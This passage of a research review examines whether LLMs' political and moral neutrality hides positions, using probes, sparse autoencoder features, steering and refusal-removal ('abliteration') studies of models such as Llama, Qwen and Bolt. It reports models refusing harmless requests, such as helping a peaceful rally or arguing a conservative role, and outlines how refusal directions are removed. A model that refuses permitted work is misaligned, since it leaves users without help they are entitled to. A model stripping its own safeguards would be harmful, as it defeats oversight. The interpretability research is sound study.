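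Tam then read the tweets that activate this feature most strongly. They contained numbered items, lettered sub-points, citations of sources and statistics, and the formal language of an investigation. Eighteen were by Republicans and two by Democrats. They covered subjects from the January 6 attack and civil rights to Afghanistan and fentanyl. She concludes that the feature encodes a formal, structured style, and that this style scores as Republican because Republicans used it more often in this set of tweets.

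A probe could plausibly pick up style instead of ideology this way. Logistic regression uses any feature that helps predict party, so if numbered lists are more common in Republican tweets, a numbered list counts as evidence of a Republican author. Post-training teaches the model to answer in organised, informative prose, often with a numbered list, which moves the activation slightly to the Republican side regardless of the answer's content. The feature was the largest contributor to the score on 83 of the 84 prompts, which is consistent with it reflecting the assistant's general style rather than a particular topic.

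The evidence is still indirect. Republicans in Congress often raised border security, fentanyl and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, so the feature may respond partly to topic. Separating style from party would take a set of tweets with as many formal Democratic tweets as formal Republican ones, and as many informal Democratic tweets as informal Republican ones.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, used this kind of design on moral questions. Each scenario came with one question about a rule and one about consequences, and permissive and prohibitive verdicts were equally common for both types. In the same Llama instruct model that Tam studied, a direction fitted to question type correlated strongly with question type (0.875) but barely with the verdict (0.002). A party probe trained on tweets balanced in this way would be much less likely to rely on formality. It could still depend on wording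 in other ways, though. When Shi tested the question-type probe on newly written questions, using a different model, it was only 59 percent accurate, while a simple keyword search reached 75 percent.

The score is also misleading for a more general reason. As with the probes trained on lawmakers, zero may not be neutral for other kinds of text. The sign of a single score therefore does not show which side a model is on, though differences in score between prompts in the same format may still be informative.

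Tam also had to explain why Llama's texts were balanced when many studies find a left-wing bias in language models. Most of those studies force a choice, such as whether to agree or disagree that the government should regulate corporations more. She argues that this format rules out a balanced answer and may therefore produce the reported bias. Her prompts let the model write as post-training taught it to. But a model with a political leaning can still write a balanced answer, so these texts do not show whether Llama has one.

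### Features that read exactly zero

Tam's stronger argument for a disconnection concerns features about policy. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, she examined the ten features that mattered most in predicting party from the autoencoder's output and found that five had recognisable political content. One responded to attacks on the Biden administration, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responded to progressive advocacy, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic. The other three covered Republican opposition rhetoric, crime and inflation, and social justice.

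When Tam ran the 84 prompts through both models, these five features were sometimes active in the base model but were at zero on every prompt in the instruct model. The instruct model also used fewer features in total, 244 compared with 706, and on an average prompt the two models shared only 18 of the 64 active features.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. The autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features and sets all the others to zero. A policy feature that responded moderately to the abortion prompt would read exactly zero if 64 others responded more strongly. Strong features for formal style and helpful explanation could therefore keep political features out of the top 64, even if the model had not lost the political information. The values before this cut-off would show whether that happened.

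The labels are also approximate. The social justice feature, labeled from tweets about abortion and guns, was active in the base model for the abortion, ACLU and Planned Parenthood prompts, but also for prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Tam trained the dictionary only on congressional tweets, so it may describe an assistant's answers poorly. Even for tweets, a probe that used the 64 features at layer 18 had an AUC of 0.911, slightly below the 0.935 for a probe that used the full activation.

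### Pushing on one feature at a time

Steering can test the connection more directly. Tam steered with two of the policy features, three features she classes as style, and, as a control, the full party direction. She added each to the activation at layer 18 while the model was writing, at strengths of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6. With 12 prompts, this produced 360 texts from each model.

The clearest change was in the base model's text about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in the federal government. Without steering, it called them a good idea and the law. A push of 6 along the anti-Biden feature made it call them "a joke", and the same push along the progressive feature made it call them a moral imperative. The instruct model described them neutrally in both cases. On abortion, the progressive feature led the base model to write about how the Hyde Amendment, which bans federal funding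 for abortion, affects poor women and people of color. The instruct model called the issue highly debated and complex. The abortion example shows less than the DEI one, because the base model had already called access to abortion a right without steering.

Tam concludes from this experiment that the features carry political content, because the base model's text changed to match them. Tam also concludes that post-training stopped the features from influencing the text, and that this affected only the writing, because the party score moved by the same amount in both models.

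The equal movement is not a finding about the models. If someone adds α times a feature's direction d to an activation h, the new score is

(h + αd) · ω = h · ω + α(d · ω)

The change, α(d · ω), does not depend on the model, so it would be the same in a model with random weights. Tam acknowledges this when she presents the scores, but later cites the equal shifts as evidence that the instruct model's internal representation still responds to steering. Testing that would mean steering at layer 18 and reading the party score several layers later, after the model could have passed on the change or cancelled it. Her earlier study trained probes at every layer of the instruct model, so most of what the test needs already exists.

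There is no base-model probe, but pushing along the features Tam found in the instruct model's activations changed the politics of the base model's text. These features must therefore have a similar meaning in both models, which is some evidence that the base model already had this structure before post-training. The instruct model clearly still has it, since the probe that separates the parties was trained on its activations.

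### Is "severed" too strong?

The instruct model's own text changed slightly. Under the anti-Biden feature, the model described DEI programmes as creating a workplace that respects the differences of all employees. Under the progressive feature, it wrote about historical and systemic barriers that have kept out marginalised groups. Tam calls this a subtle shift in framing and notes that both texts remain informative and non-partisan. If the connection between the features and the text were fully severed, the framing would presumably not have changed either.

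More seriously, *The Amplifying Mirror* reports that pushing along the whole party direction at layer 18 reversed this same instruct model's stance. Given "Medicare for All would", the model described comprehensive coverage for every American when pushed left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. On a $15 minimum wage, it cited higher earnings for millions of low-paid workers under one push and the cost to the average family under the other. It often attributed invented statements to real people and organisations on the matching political side.

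Steering did not always move the text in the intended direction. Steering right on repealing Obamacare produced a text in which medical associations opposed repeal, and steering left on adding seats to the Supreme Court produced a warning against the idea, attributed to Barack Obama. Steering also changed answers about the American Dream and about where to move in the United States, with Oklahoma City and Omaha replacing Austin and Portland. It had no visible effect on advice about cars or home energy.

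Several differences could explain why the instruct model changed sides in one study and stayed balanced in the other:

| | *The Amplifying Mirror* | *The Neutral Mask* |
|---|---|---|
| What Tam pushed along | The whole party direction | Single features, with the whole direction as a control |
| Strength | 15 to 30% of the activation's length | 3 or 6 units |
| Number of prompts | 150 | 12 |
| Form of the instruct model's text | Continues the unfinished sentence | Mostly replies as an assistant |
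| Outcome in the instruct model | Several reversals of stance | Balanced text |

The units make the strengths hard to compare. An activation has a length, or norm, and a push of 6 is large if the norm is 20 but tiny if it is 400. Norms grow with the size of the model, so *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) expresses steering strength as a fraction of the norm. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steers single features at strengths from 8 to 14 in a Llama model and from 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. Strength 6 is therefore not unusually high for a Llama model, though the right strength also depends on the layer and the feature.

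Steering strength can be roughly converted to a percentage of the norm, because Shi also steered the Llama 3.1 8B instruct model and matched a strength of 2 to about 9 to 14 percent of the norm. At that rate, a strength of 6 would be 27 to 42 percent, at least as large as the pushes in the earlier study. But most of the push went in directions that have little to do with party. A push of 6 along the anti-Biden feature moved the party score by 1.46, while the same push along the whole party direction moved it by 12. The part along the party direction was therefore only about 3 to 5 percent of the norm, compared with 15 to 30 percent in the earlier study. These are only estimates, since Shi worked at a different layer and with a compressed version of the model.

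The pushes in the later study were strong enough to change what the base model wrote, so post-training did make the model more resistant to them. The two results are consistent if post-training raised the strength needed to change the text. "Weakened" would describe this better than "severed". Tam herself writes that the partisan geometry remains available for steering and cites the earlier reversals as proof, which is hard to reconcile with a severed path. The control condition pushed both models along the whole party direction with the same 12 prompts, so its outputs could settle much of this, but Tam reports only the change in score and prints none of the text.

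The form of the instruct model's text may matter as much as the strength of the push. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the instruct model completed "Medicare for All would" the way a news article or column might. In the later study, it started a new sentence and explained what Medicare for All is.

The earlier study also included a condition in which Tam removed the party component instead of adding to it:

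h′ = h − (h · ω)ω

With ω scaled to length 1, this sets the score to zero. On the Medicare sentence, the model then wrote that the policy would be "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", which is a conservative argument. Tam suggests that the model as a whole may lean to one side, that one direction may not capture all of partisanship, or that later layers may restore what she removed.

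The scores from the later study suggest a simpler explanation. The instruct model's score on a prompt is usually around 0.17, while the steering experiments shifted the score by several units. Setting such a small score to zero hardly changes the activation, so the text was probably close to what the model would have written without intervention. If so, the instruct model took a side on Medicare when it was completing a sentence, but described the same policy neutrally when it was replying as an assistant. Its neutrality would then depend on the format of the prompt as well as on what post-training did to its political features.

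### Could the format have narrowed the scores?

The format could also have affected the scores themselves. Meta's documentation page *Llama 3.1* specifies plain text for a base model. For an instruct model, it specifies that the user's message goes between special markers, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If Tam followed these rules, the base model's last token was part of the sentence, such as "be", "was" or "promotes", while the instruct model's last token was the same for all 84 prompts. The activation at a fixed token still carries information about the message before it, but it starts from the same list of numbers for every prompt, and the model is always about to begin a reply. The instruct model's activations would therefore probably be more alike across prompts than the base model's.

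Tam does not say whether she used the chat format, but the assistant-style replies suggest that she did. Other evidence shows that the format's markers matter. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with its chat version and finds that 40 percent of the chat-specific features are active mainly on such markers. In one experiment, the researchers used the chat model's activations at the markers and the base model's everywhere else. This reproduced the chat model's predictions at least as well as giving the base model the half of the features most specific to chat.

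If the prompts all had the same last token, that would help explain why Tam's scores fell in a narrow range, why there were few distinct features, and why feature 32143 appeared on prompts about topics as different as abortion and evolution. That feature might respond to the start of an assistant's turn, just before a formal answer.

The scores would still be useful, since people normally use an instruct model in the chat format. But the comparison would have changed both the model and the place where Tam read the activation. Giving the instruct model the same sentences as plain text, without the chat format, would separate the two effects. If its scores stayed narrow, the likely cause would be post-training, and if they spread out again, it would be the chat format.

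### How far the result extends

Tam attributes the change to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of post-training that uses human rankings. But comparing the instruct model with the base model cannot show whether the instruct model learned to hedge during that stage or during the earlier training on example answers. She studied only Llama 3.1 8B, and she warns that models trained with other raters and methods may behave differently. She mentions Grok as a likely exception because its developer wanted it to have a distinctive voice.

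Her main practical worry is that a conversation could undo the neutrality. A user's remarks may reveal which party the user supports, and she argues that even a small shift could make the answers partisan because the Republican and Democratic features nearly cancel (0.232 against 0.191). Her own steering results count against this mechanism. The instruct model's text stayed balanced even when steering moved the score by more than 1, several times the total on either side, so a change of a few hundredths should not make it partisan. Stated identities did change the answers of several assistants in Timoneda's audit, but those assistants may have learned to agree with the user, which would not require any shift along the party direction.

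## Does an outright political refusal conceal a position?

An outright refusal gives the reader nothing to examine, not even the description of the dispute that a hedged answer provides. For example, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a Chinese model, answered English questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown with "I cannot provide information on this topic."

A model that refuses a political question outright may have an accurate answer and withhold it, may have learned a different, official answer in training, or may be unable to answer at all. If researchers could stop the model from refusing without changing anything else about it, its next answers would help distinguish these explanations. They would be accurate if the model had been withholding them, official if training had replaced the accurate answer, and wrong or empty if the model had no answer.

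A refusal can withhold a fact or an opinion. Researchers can check a recovered answer about whether soldiers fired on civilians in Beijing in June 1989 against the historical record, but no such record exists for whether Taiwan should declare independence. A model could contain every detail of the crackdown and have no opinion about Taiwan's future. Most of the evidence comes from censored topics in Chinese politics and concerns facts, so it reveals little about whether an assistant that refuses the abortion question has an opinion about abortion.

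### Facts that a model knows but does not state

The best evidence of withholding comes from unaltered models. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on the language of the question. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked nine models with published weights about Chinese politics. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 questions accurately and in detail in English, but refused some of them in Chinese, including ones about Tiananmen and Hong Kong.

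Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that differed in one respect at a time. Chinese-developed models refused more often when a request concerned China than when the same request concerned a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. They refused some requests that involved only criticism, although they could tell criticism from organising, so misunderstanding does not explain all of these refusals. A model that refuses to help with a pro-government rally presumably does not do so out of opposition to the government, so the refusal alone does not show which side, if any, the model favours.

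Frank removed the internal signal for politically sensitive topics from four models. According to Frank, three of them then answered accurately: GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. But when people coded the answers by hand, accurate ones rose only from 15 to 17 of 32, and partly accurate ones from 5 to 7, which is little evidence that the models had been withholding facts. Based on the counts in the other categories, at most one of the 32 answers before the change was a refusal. These models were already answering nearly every question, often correctly, so the experiment could reveal little about what their refusals had hidden.

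The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, originally refused 24 percent of a larger set of 72 questions. After the change, none of the 96 answers that Frank examined was a refusal, but only 1 percent were accurate. Of the answers, 39 percent described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Another 20 percent gave a wrong date, 14 percent went off topic and 19 percent were garbled.

Frank's explanation is that this model's signal for sensitivity overlaps with its knowledge of the events, so removing the signal damaged the knowledge. If so, the errors do not show that the original Qwen3-8B lacked this knowledge. A different alteration of the same model produced no wrong events in 48 answers, but none of the answers was fully accurate. Frank also ran a check on ten separate questions, but the unaltered model refused none of them, so the check could not confirm that the change removes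 refusals.

A model can recognise that a subject is politically sensitive without refusing to discuss it or favouring a side, so the signal itself is not a position. Frank trained a probe on five sensitive topics and tested it on a sixth. Its average accuracy was 94 to 100 percent, depending on the model, though there were only 48 questions in total. Another Chinese model, Yi-1.5-9B, carried a similar signal but refused none of the English questions.

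### When the refusals go and the official answer stays

Some models give an official answer to political questions instead of refusing. Frank compared four Qwen models on 16 questions in Chinese. An automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (Chinese government talking points).

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
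| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

On matching questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings, the same models scored about 1. The exact scores are uncertain because the judge tends to label answers as evasive when people do not. In a separate set of 96 answers, it labelled 43 as evasive, and a human rater agreed on 14. But a test that counted only refusals would rate the two newest models as the least restricted of the four.

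*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) examines how models answer once they no longer refuse. Ko compared two models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, with versions that other people had altered to stop them refusing. Each of the four answered 27 open questions about Taiwan and related topics in English, in Traditional Chinese characters (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong) and in Simplified Chinese characters (used in mainland China). The Simplified questions were converted character by character from the Traditional ones, so the two Chinese versions differed only in script. Each model answered each version of a question three times, giving 972 answers in total.

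The original Qwen refused in 26 of 243 answers. When Ko asked about 1989, it refused 23 of the 27 times and gave the official account without details the other four. The altered Qwen never refused, but it still used some official wording, such as calling the events of 1989 a "turmoil" in its own voice. The phrase "an inalienable part of China", or a close variant, appeared in 166 of the original's answers and 115 of the altered version's.

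Ko also measured how readily the models agreed with 22 pairs of opposing statements. In most pairs, one statement fits the constitution and government of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and the other gives Beijing's position. In the pairs about 1989, one fits the documented record and the other the official account. The index is the average over pairs of

P(yes | Taiwanese or documented side) − P(yes | Beijing's side)

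where P(yes) is the probability that the model agrees with the statement. It is 1 if the model always agrees with the first side and rejects the second, and −1 if it does the reverse. The results for Qwen were:

| | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index for Taiwan's status, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Index for Taiwan's status, altered | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
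| Index for 1989, original | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Index for 1989, altered | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Agrees that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, original | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| Agrees that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, altered | 77% | 98% | 80% |

The explanation differs by subject. The original model mostly refused questions about 1989, and the altered model's answers moved clearly towards the historical record, as they would if the original had been withholding facts. On Taiwan, the original seldom refused and openly stated Beijing's position, which the altered model largely kept.

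A model can give an official answer without having been deliberately censored. The original Bolt model from NVIDIA, an American company, refused only once in 243 answers. Its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was still 91 percent when the statement was in Simplified characters, compared with 6 percent in Traditional characters and 3 percent in English. After the alteration, the gap between the two scripts on the index went from 0.53 to 0.51 in Bolt and from 0.29 to 0.35 in Qwen. Control statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed almost no gap, so the models were not simply worse at reading Simplified Chinese.

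Ko suggests that models use the script as a cue to what kind of text they are continuing. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, 14.5 percent of the Simplified ones that mentioned Taiwan used terms typical of Beijing's position, compared with 3.9 percent of the Traditional ones. Ko could not check the models' own training data, but if this explanation is right, Bolt's answer is a prediction of what writers in each script usually claim, not a position it holds regardless of script. Such prediction is one of the rival explanations for a partisan score.

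Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, writes that the Taiwanese side of each pair follows his own position. He publishes the results pair by pair so that readers can apply a different standard. The sovereignty pairs mix facts, such as who governs Taiwan, with opinions, such as who should decide its future. Both models were heavily compressed, and independent raters have not yet coded the open answers.

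### Why an altered model is a different witness

Ko's larger test did not support the idea that refusal training hides a political view, although a pilot test of Bolt had seemed to reveal one closer to Beijing's. In the pilot, the original Bolt answered no when asked in Traditional Chinese whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, and the altered Bolt answered yes. But the probability of "yes" had risen only from 42 to 60 percent, which changed the answer because the original probability was already close to half. The probability of "yes" also rose, from 22 to 51 percent, when the question was whether Taiwan is a country, so the altered Bolt had become more likely to agree with either side. In the larger test, the index for Bolt moved slightly towards the Taiwanese side.

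Such side effects can appear in tasks that have nothing to do with refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked two models and their altered versions to predict whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall each week. The originals never refused, so there was no withheld answer to uncover. Even so, the altered versions differed over 21,600 predictions:

| | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
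|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of predicted rises | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Change in average stated confidence (0–1 scale) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism, original | 3.68 | 3.46 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism, altered | 2.73 | 1.29 |

Fafuła is an independent researcher, and the study is a draft about financial predictions, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to politics. The drop in words of uncertainty still matters for research on hedging. If an altered model writes about abortion with fewer doubts than the original, the alteration may have produced the firmer tone, and attributing the same view to the original requires further evidence. Correct answers about 1989 are easier to attribute to the original, because an alteration that adds no information is unlikely to produce a detailed and accurate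 account by chance. A yes or no on a contested opinion requires no such knowledge, so a general shift towards agreement can produce it.

### Can a refusal come from a lack of ability?

A model might also refuse a harmless political request because it lacks the ability to comply. *When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025) tests this idea with a property called ideological depth, which covers how reliably a model follows instructions to take a political perspective and how many internal features it has for representing political ideas.

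Kabir compared the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 126 political questions, each with two possible answers. Each model was tested in nine conditions, which combined three roles (itself, a liberal or a conservative) with three argument settings (no added argument, a liberal one or a conservative one). Kabir counted any response without a usable answer as a refusal. Gemma readily took on both political roles, but Llama often refused when told to answer as a conservative, especially on socially contentious topics.

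Steering produced a similar difference between the models. When Kabir pushed their activations in a conservative direction, Gemma gave more conservative answers, while Llama mainly refused more. In a preliminary test, steering could lower Gemma's probability of a liberal answer from nearly 100 percent to 45 percent, but Llama's only from 96 to 80 percent.

Kabir then used sparse autoencoders to count the features that responded to the 126 statements, and found 18,458 in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. The average statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. When Kabir removed Gemma's 71 most politically relevant features, the model's refusals rose sharply on most topics. Kabir concludes that Llama refuses because it lacks the features needed to reason from the requested perspective.

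The feature counts only weakly support this. They include every feature that responded to a political statement, whether or not the feature itself was political. They also come from two separately trained autoencoders, and how an autoencoder is trained affects how many features respond at once. Both could hold about 131,000 features, but the one for Llama was trained on the base model, while Kabir studied the instruct model.

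Removing features from Gemma shows that damage can cause refusals, but not that it caused Llama's. Kabir acknowledges that some of Gemma's new failures may reflect a broader loss of ability. Removing 71 equally active but unrelated features for comparison would show whether the political content mattered.

There is also evidence that Llama can make at least some conservative arguments. In Tam's earlier study, the same instruct model argued against Medicare for All when she steered it to the right. Llama may lack other conservative arguments, or it may have learned to refuse to make them on sensitive topics. Learned refusal would also explain why its refusals were concentrated on socially contentious issues. Even if Kabir is right that Llama can't answer when assigned a conservative role, it could still have a view of its own or have none.

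### A refusal to give an opinion

In one question, Ko asks directly for an opinion: "Do you support Taiwan independence?" In Chinese, the original and altered versions of Bolt gave 12 answers in total, eight of which said only that the model was a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers. The alteration did not remove this reply, so a model that no longer refuses can still avoid giving an opinion. Ko describes the reply as a learned template, and it may well have a different internal cause from a refusal.

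When asked the question three times in English, the original Bolt said twice that it took no side. The third time, it said that its position was based on the One China principle, Beijing's official stance, and that it did not support Taiwan independence. This answer could reveal a withheld opinion, but it occurred only once and fits poorly with the rest of the model's behaviour. On the English statement pairs about Taiwan's status, the model scored 0.57 towards the Taiwanese side. That score does not strictly contradict the answer, since one can accept that Taiwan governs itself and still oppose a declaration of independence. But a language model that chooses its words at random from likely ones will sometimes produce a committed answer even if it has no stable opinion. To count as a leaning, the opposition to independence would have to recur when Ko repeated and reworded the question.

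## Does a hedged moral answer hide a verdict?

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence to protect someone else, and the assistant explains both sides without choosing. The answer hides a verdict if the model's activations clearly favour yes or no while its text favours neither. Only a probe that responds to verdicts can show this, but most moral probes detect whether a text is about morality or what kind of moral reasoning it uses. A model could represent both without favouring yes or no.

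### Topics, theories and verdicts

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small base model whose developer, Ai2, publishes copies saved during training. The probes had to distinguish moral from neutral sentences in 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". By training step 4,000, after about 8 billion of the finished model's 2.2 trillion training tokens, they did so with about 95 percent accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers. Since the sentences in a pair differ by one word, a probe can succeed by detecting the topic from a word such as "betrayed".

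A harder set of 200 pairs comes closer to testing for a verdict. For example, "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" becomes a worse act when "humiliate" replaces "protect". Individual words still help predict the label, and a classifier that sees only those words gets 63 percent of the sentences right. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained a probe on three types of pair and tested it on a fourth that shares almost none of the key words. The probe still worked, which suggests that the model combines an act with its motive or target. But these cases are clear-cut, and the labels record the researcher's view of each act, not an answer from the model.

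A companion study, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), separates moral content into six concerns from a theory in psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, a separate probe learned to tell sentences about it from neutral ones. In OLMo-2 1B and a related model, OLMoE, every probe reached 100 percent accuracy at its best layer. The test sets had at most 16 sentences, so the true accuracy could be as low as 79 percent. The study calls these concerns frameworks, but they are closer to topics than to theories of right and wrong.

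The same study includes 300 short dilemmas written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony, so care conflicts with authority. Probes for the 15 pairs of concerns distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences with an average accuracy of 94.2 percent at their best layers. Each probe was tested on about four test pairs. The directions for the two concerns in a dilemma explained only about 12 percent of the dilemma's own direction. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents moral tension rather than a judgment it has already resolved.

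The experiment cannot support the second half of that conclusion. No label recorded whether the nurse acted rightly, so the probes could not learn to detect a verdict even if the model had one. The unexplained 88 percent may also include subject matter, wording and noise, because each probe fit 2,049 coefficients to 16 pairs of sentences.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, decode frameworks in the philosopher's sense. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B judged 1,200 scenarios, writing out four steps of reasoning for each. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points per step among five theories: Kantian duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on what people could agree to. A linear probe tried to predict this division, y, from the activation at the step's last token. Huang and colleagues measured the error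 of its prediction, ŷ, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match:

D(y‖ŷ) = Σₖ yₖ log(yₖ / ŷₖ)

At the best layer, the probe's error was 0.123 for Llama and 0.137 for Qwen, compared with 0.159 and 0.165 for a baseline that used only the step number. The probe's accuracy in identifying the leading theory rose from 43 percent to 63 percent in Llama and 67 percent in Qwen by the fourth step. These gains are modest and may come from the text the model had just written, since the labels describe that text.

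Knowing which moral theory a model uses would not reveal its verdict. Huang and colleagues give the example of two models that both conclude that a doctor may break confidentiality. One weighs consequences throughout, while the other starts from duty, moves to character and ends with costs and benefits. The leading theory changed in more than half of the transitions between reasoning steps. The models had to give a final answer to every scenario, so no verdict was hidden.

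### Moral verdicts and other evaluations

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) study verdicts in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They gave 14 models with 1 to 14 billion weights unfinished sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and compared the probabilities of words such as "justified" and "wrong". In each model, they located ten attention heads that carry the preference between such words by copying a head's output from one version of a phrase into another, for example from comforting a crying child to mocking one, and measuring how much the answer changed.

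The verdict depends partly on these heads, since removing their output cut the preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a standard set of moral questions, removing their output cut the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 percent, while removing ten random heads cut it by 1 to 3 percent.

But the heads are not specific to morality. Liga and colleagues tested them on pairs that differ in prudence, etiquette, beauty or quality of evidence, and the heads accounted for the same share of the effect as on moral pairs (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.07). When the prompt left out the word "morally", the heads also accounted for as much of the effect on phrases in which something good or bad simply happens to a person. The sparse autoencoder features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally".

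A score that looks like a moral verdict may therefore reflect only whether the text is mentioning something good or bad. In a balanced answer on euthanasia, the score could rise when the text mentions relief from pain and fall when it mentions pressure on the elderly, much as the party score followed each argument in Mistral's essay on abortion.

The heads also mattered when nothing in the prompt asked for a judgment, so a model may evaluate conduct without being told to, which leaves room for an unstated verdict. But the cases had obvious answers, because Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of five annotators agreed on the better version. They also gave the instruct models plain text instead of the chat format, where hedging normally occurs.

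### What a refusal responds to

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looks for verdicts in the chat format in four instruct models: OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. The study compares two directions, both computed from activations just before the reply. The refusal direction is the average difference between requests a model refuses and requests it answers. The judgment direction is the average difference between cases where the model goes on to approve and cases where it goes on to disapprove. Because the judgment direction compares scenarios with the same correct answer, it tracks the verdict the model is about to give rather than the scenario's content.

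A third object, the moral subspace, represents moral content. It combines three directions, each separating moral from neutral text in a different dataset. In OLMo-3, this subspace was nearly in its final form by the end of the base model's training. Post-training rotated it by about 40 degrees during the stage that uses example answers, and later stages did not rotate it further. The base model had only a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Post-training seems to have kept the model's representation of moral content and added most of the refusal mechanism. This does not show that the model kept any moral verdicts, since the subspace separates moral text from neutral text, not right from wrong.

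Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal and judgment directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. Chance could produce values this large, so the test detected no overlap.

The test could only have detected a large overlap. Just before the reply, the activations vary mostly along 8 to 15 dimensions, although each activation contains thousands of numbers. Two random directions in a 15-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/√15, or 0.26, positive or negative. In OLMo-3, the cosine would have had to reach about 0.46 to count as an overlap. A cosine of 0.10 is ordinary for two unrelated directions, so the low values in OLMo-3 and Llama may not show the active separation that Reblitz-Richardson infers from them.

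### Swapping parts of two requests

Even perpendicular directions could draw on the same information, so Reblitz-Richardson tested what each decision depends on in OLMo-3. The test used 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as a request for help with embezzling an employer's money and a request for help with managing it honestly. The procedure copies part of the internal state from one request into the other and measures how far the scores for refusal and judgment move. Restricting the copy to k moral directions gives the ratio

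R(k) = change when only k moral directions are copied / change when everything is copied

If a decision draws on moral content broadly, R should keep growing as k increases.

| Moral directions copied (k) | Judgment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

As more moral directions were copied, the effect on OLMo-3's judgments kept growing, while the effect on its refusals levelled off at about a quarter of the full change. Copying a single direction for harm moved refusal by 0.33 of the full change, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model's refusals depend on a narrow signal that a request is harmful, while its judgments use much more of the moral content.

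The levelling off appeared in both batches of pairs, but the gap between the two curves is less certain. The study gives no confidence interval for the gap at each value of k, and the interval for a related difference runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo-3 is also an unusual model for studying refusal, because it refused only about 17 percent of the most harmful requests on a test that raised severity in steps.

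The result does not hold for every model. In Llama, the moral directions produced 0.85 of the full change in refusal and 0.79 in judgment, so both seem to depend on broad moral content. Qwen's refusals depended on more than the harm signal, but 19 pairs were too few to show how much more. GPT-OSS resembled OLMo-3, though that evidence is only correlational.

For a model like OLMo-3, then, a refusal is poor evidence of disapproval. If it refused a question about euthanasia for the same reason, the refusal would show that the question had set off the harm signal, but the model might still be inclined to call euthanasia acceptable. The information needed for a judgment would still be available, since changing OLMo-3 to stop it refusing only lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.73. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while random changes of the same kind left it at about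 0.75. A Llama model that no longer refuses may therefore give a different verdict than the original would have.

The study does not find a concealed verdict. Models openly disapprove of embezzlement, and Reblitz-Richardson did not measure the judgment score while a model declined a contested question. A refusal to discuss euthanasia might also depend on a signal for sensitive topics, like the one Frank found for Chinese politics, rather than on harm. Hedging may work differently from refusal, because a model that hedges still answers.

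### When a hedge is accurate

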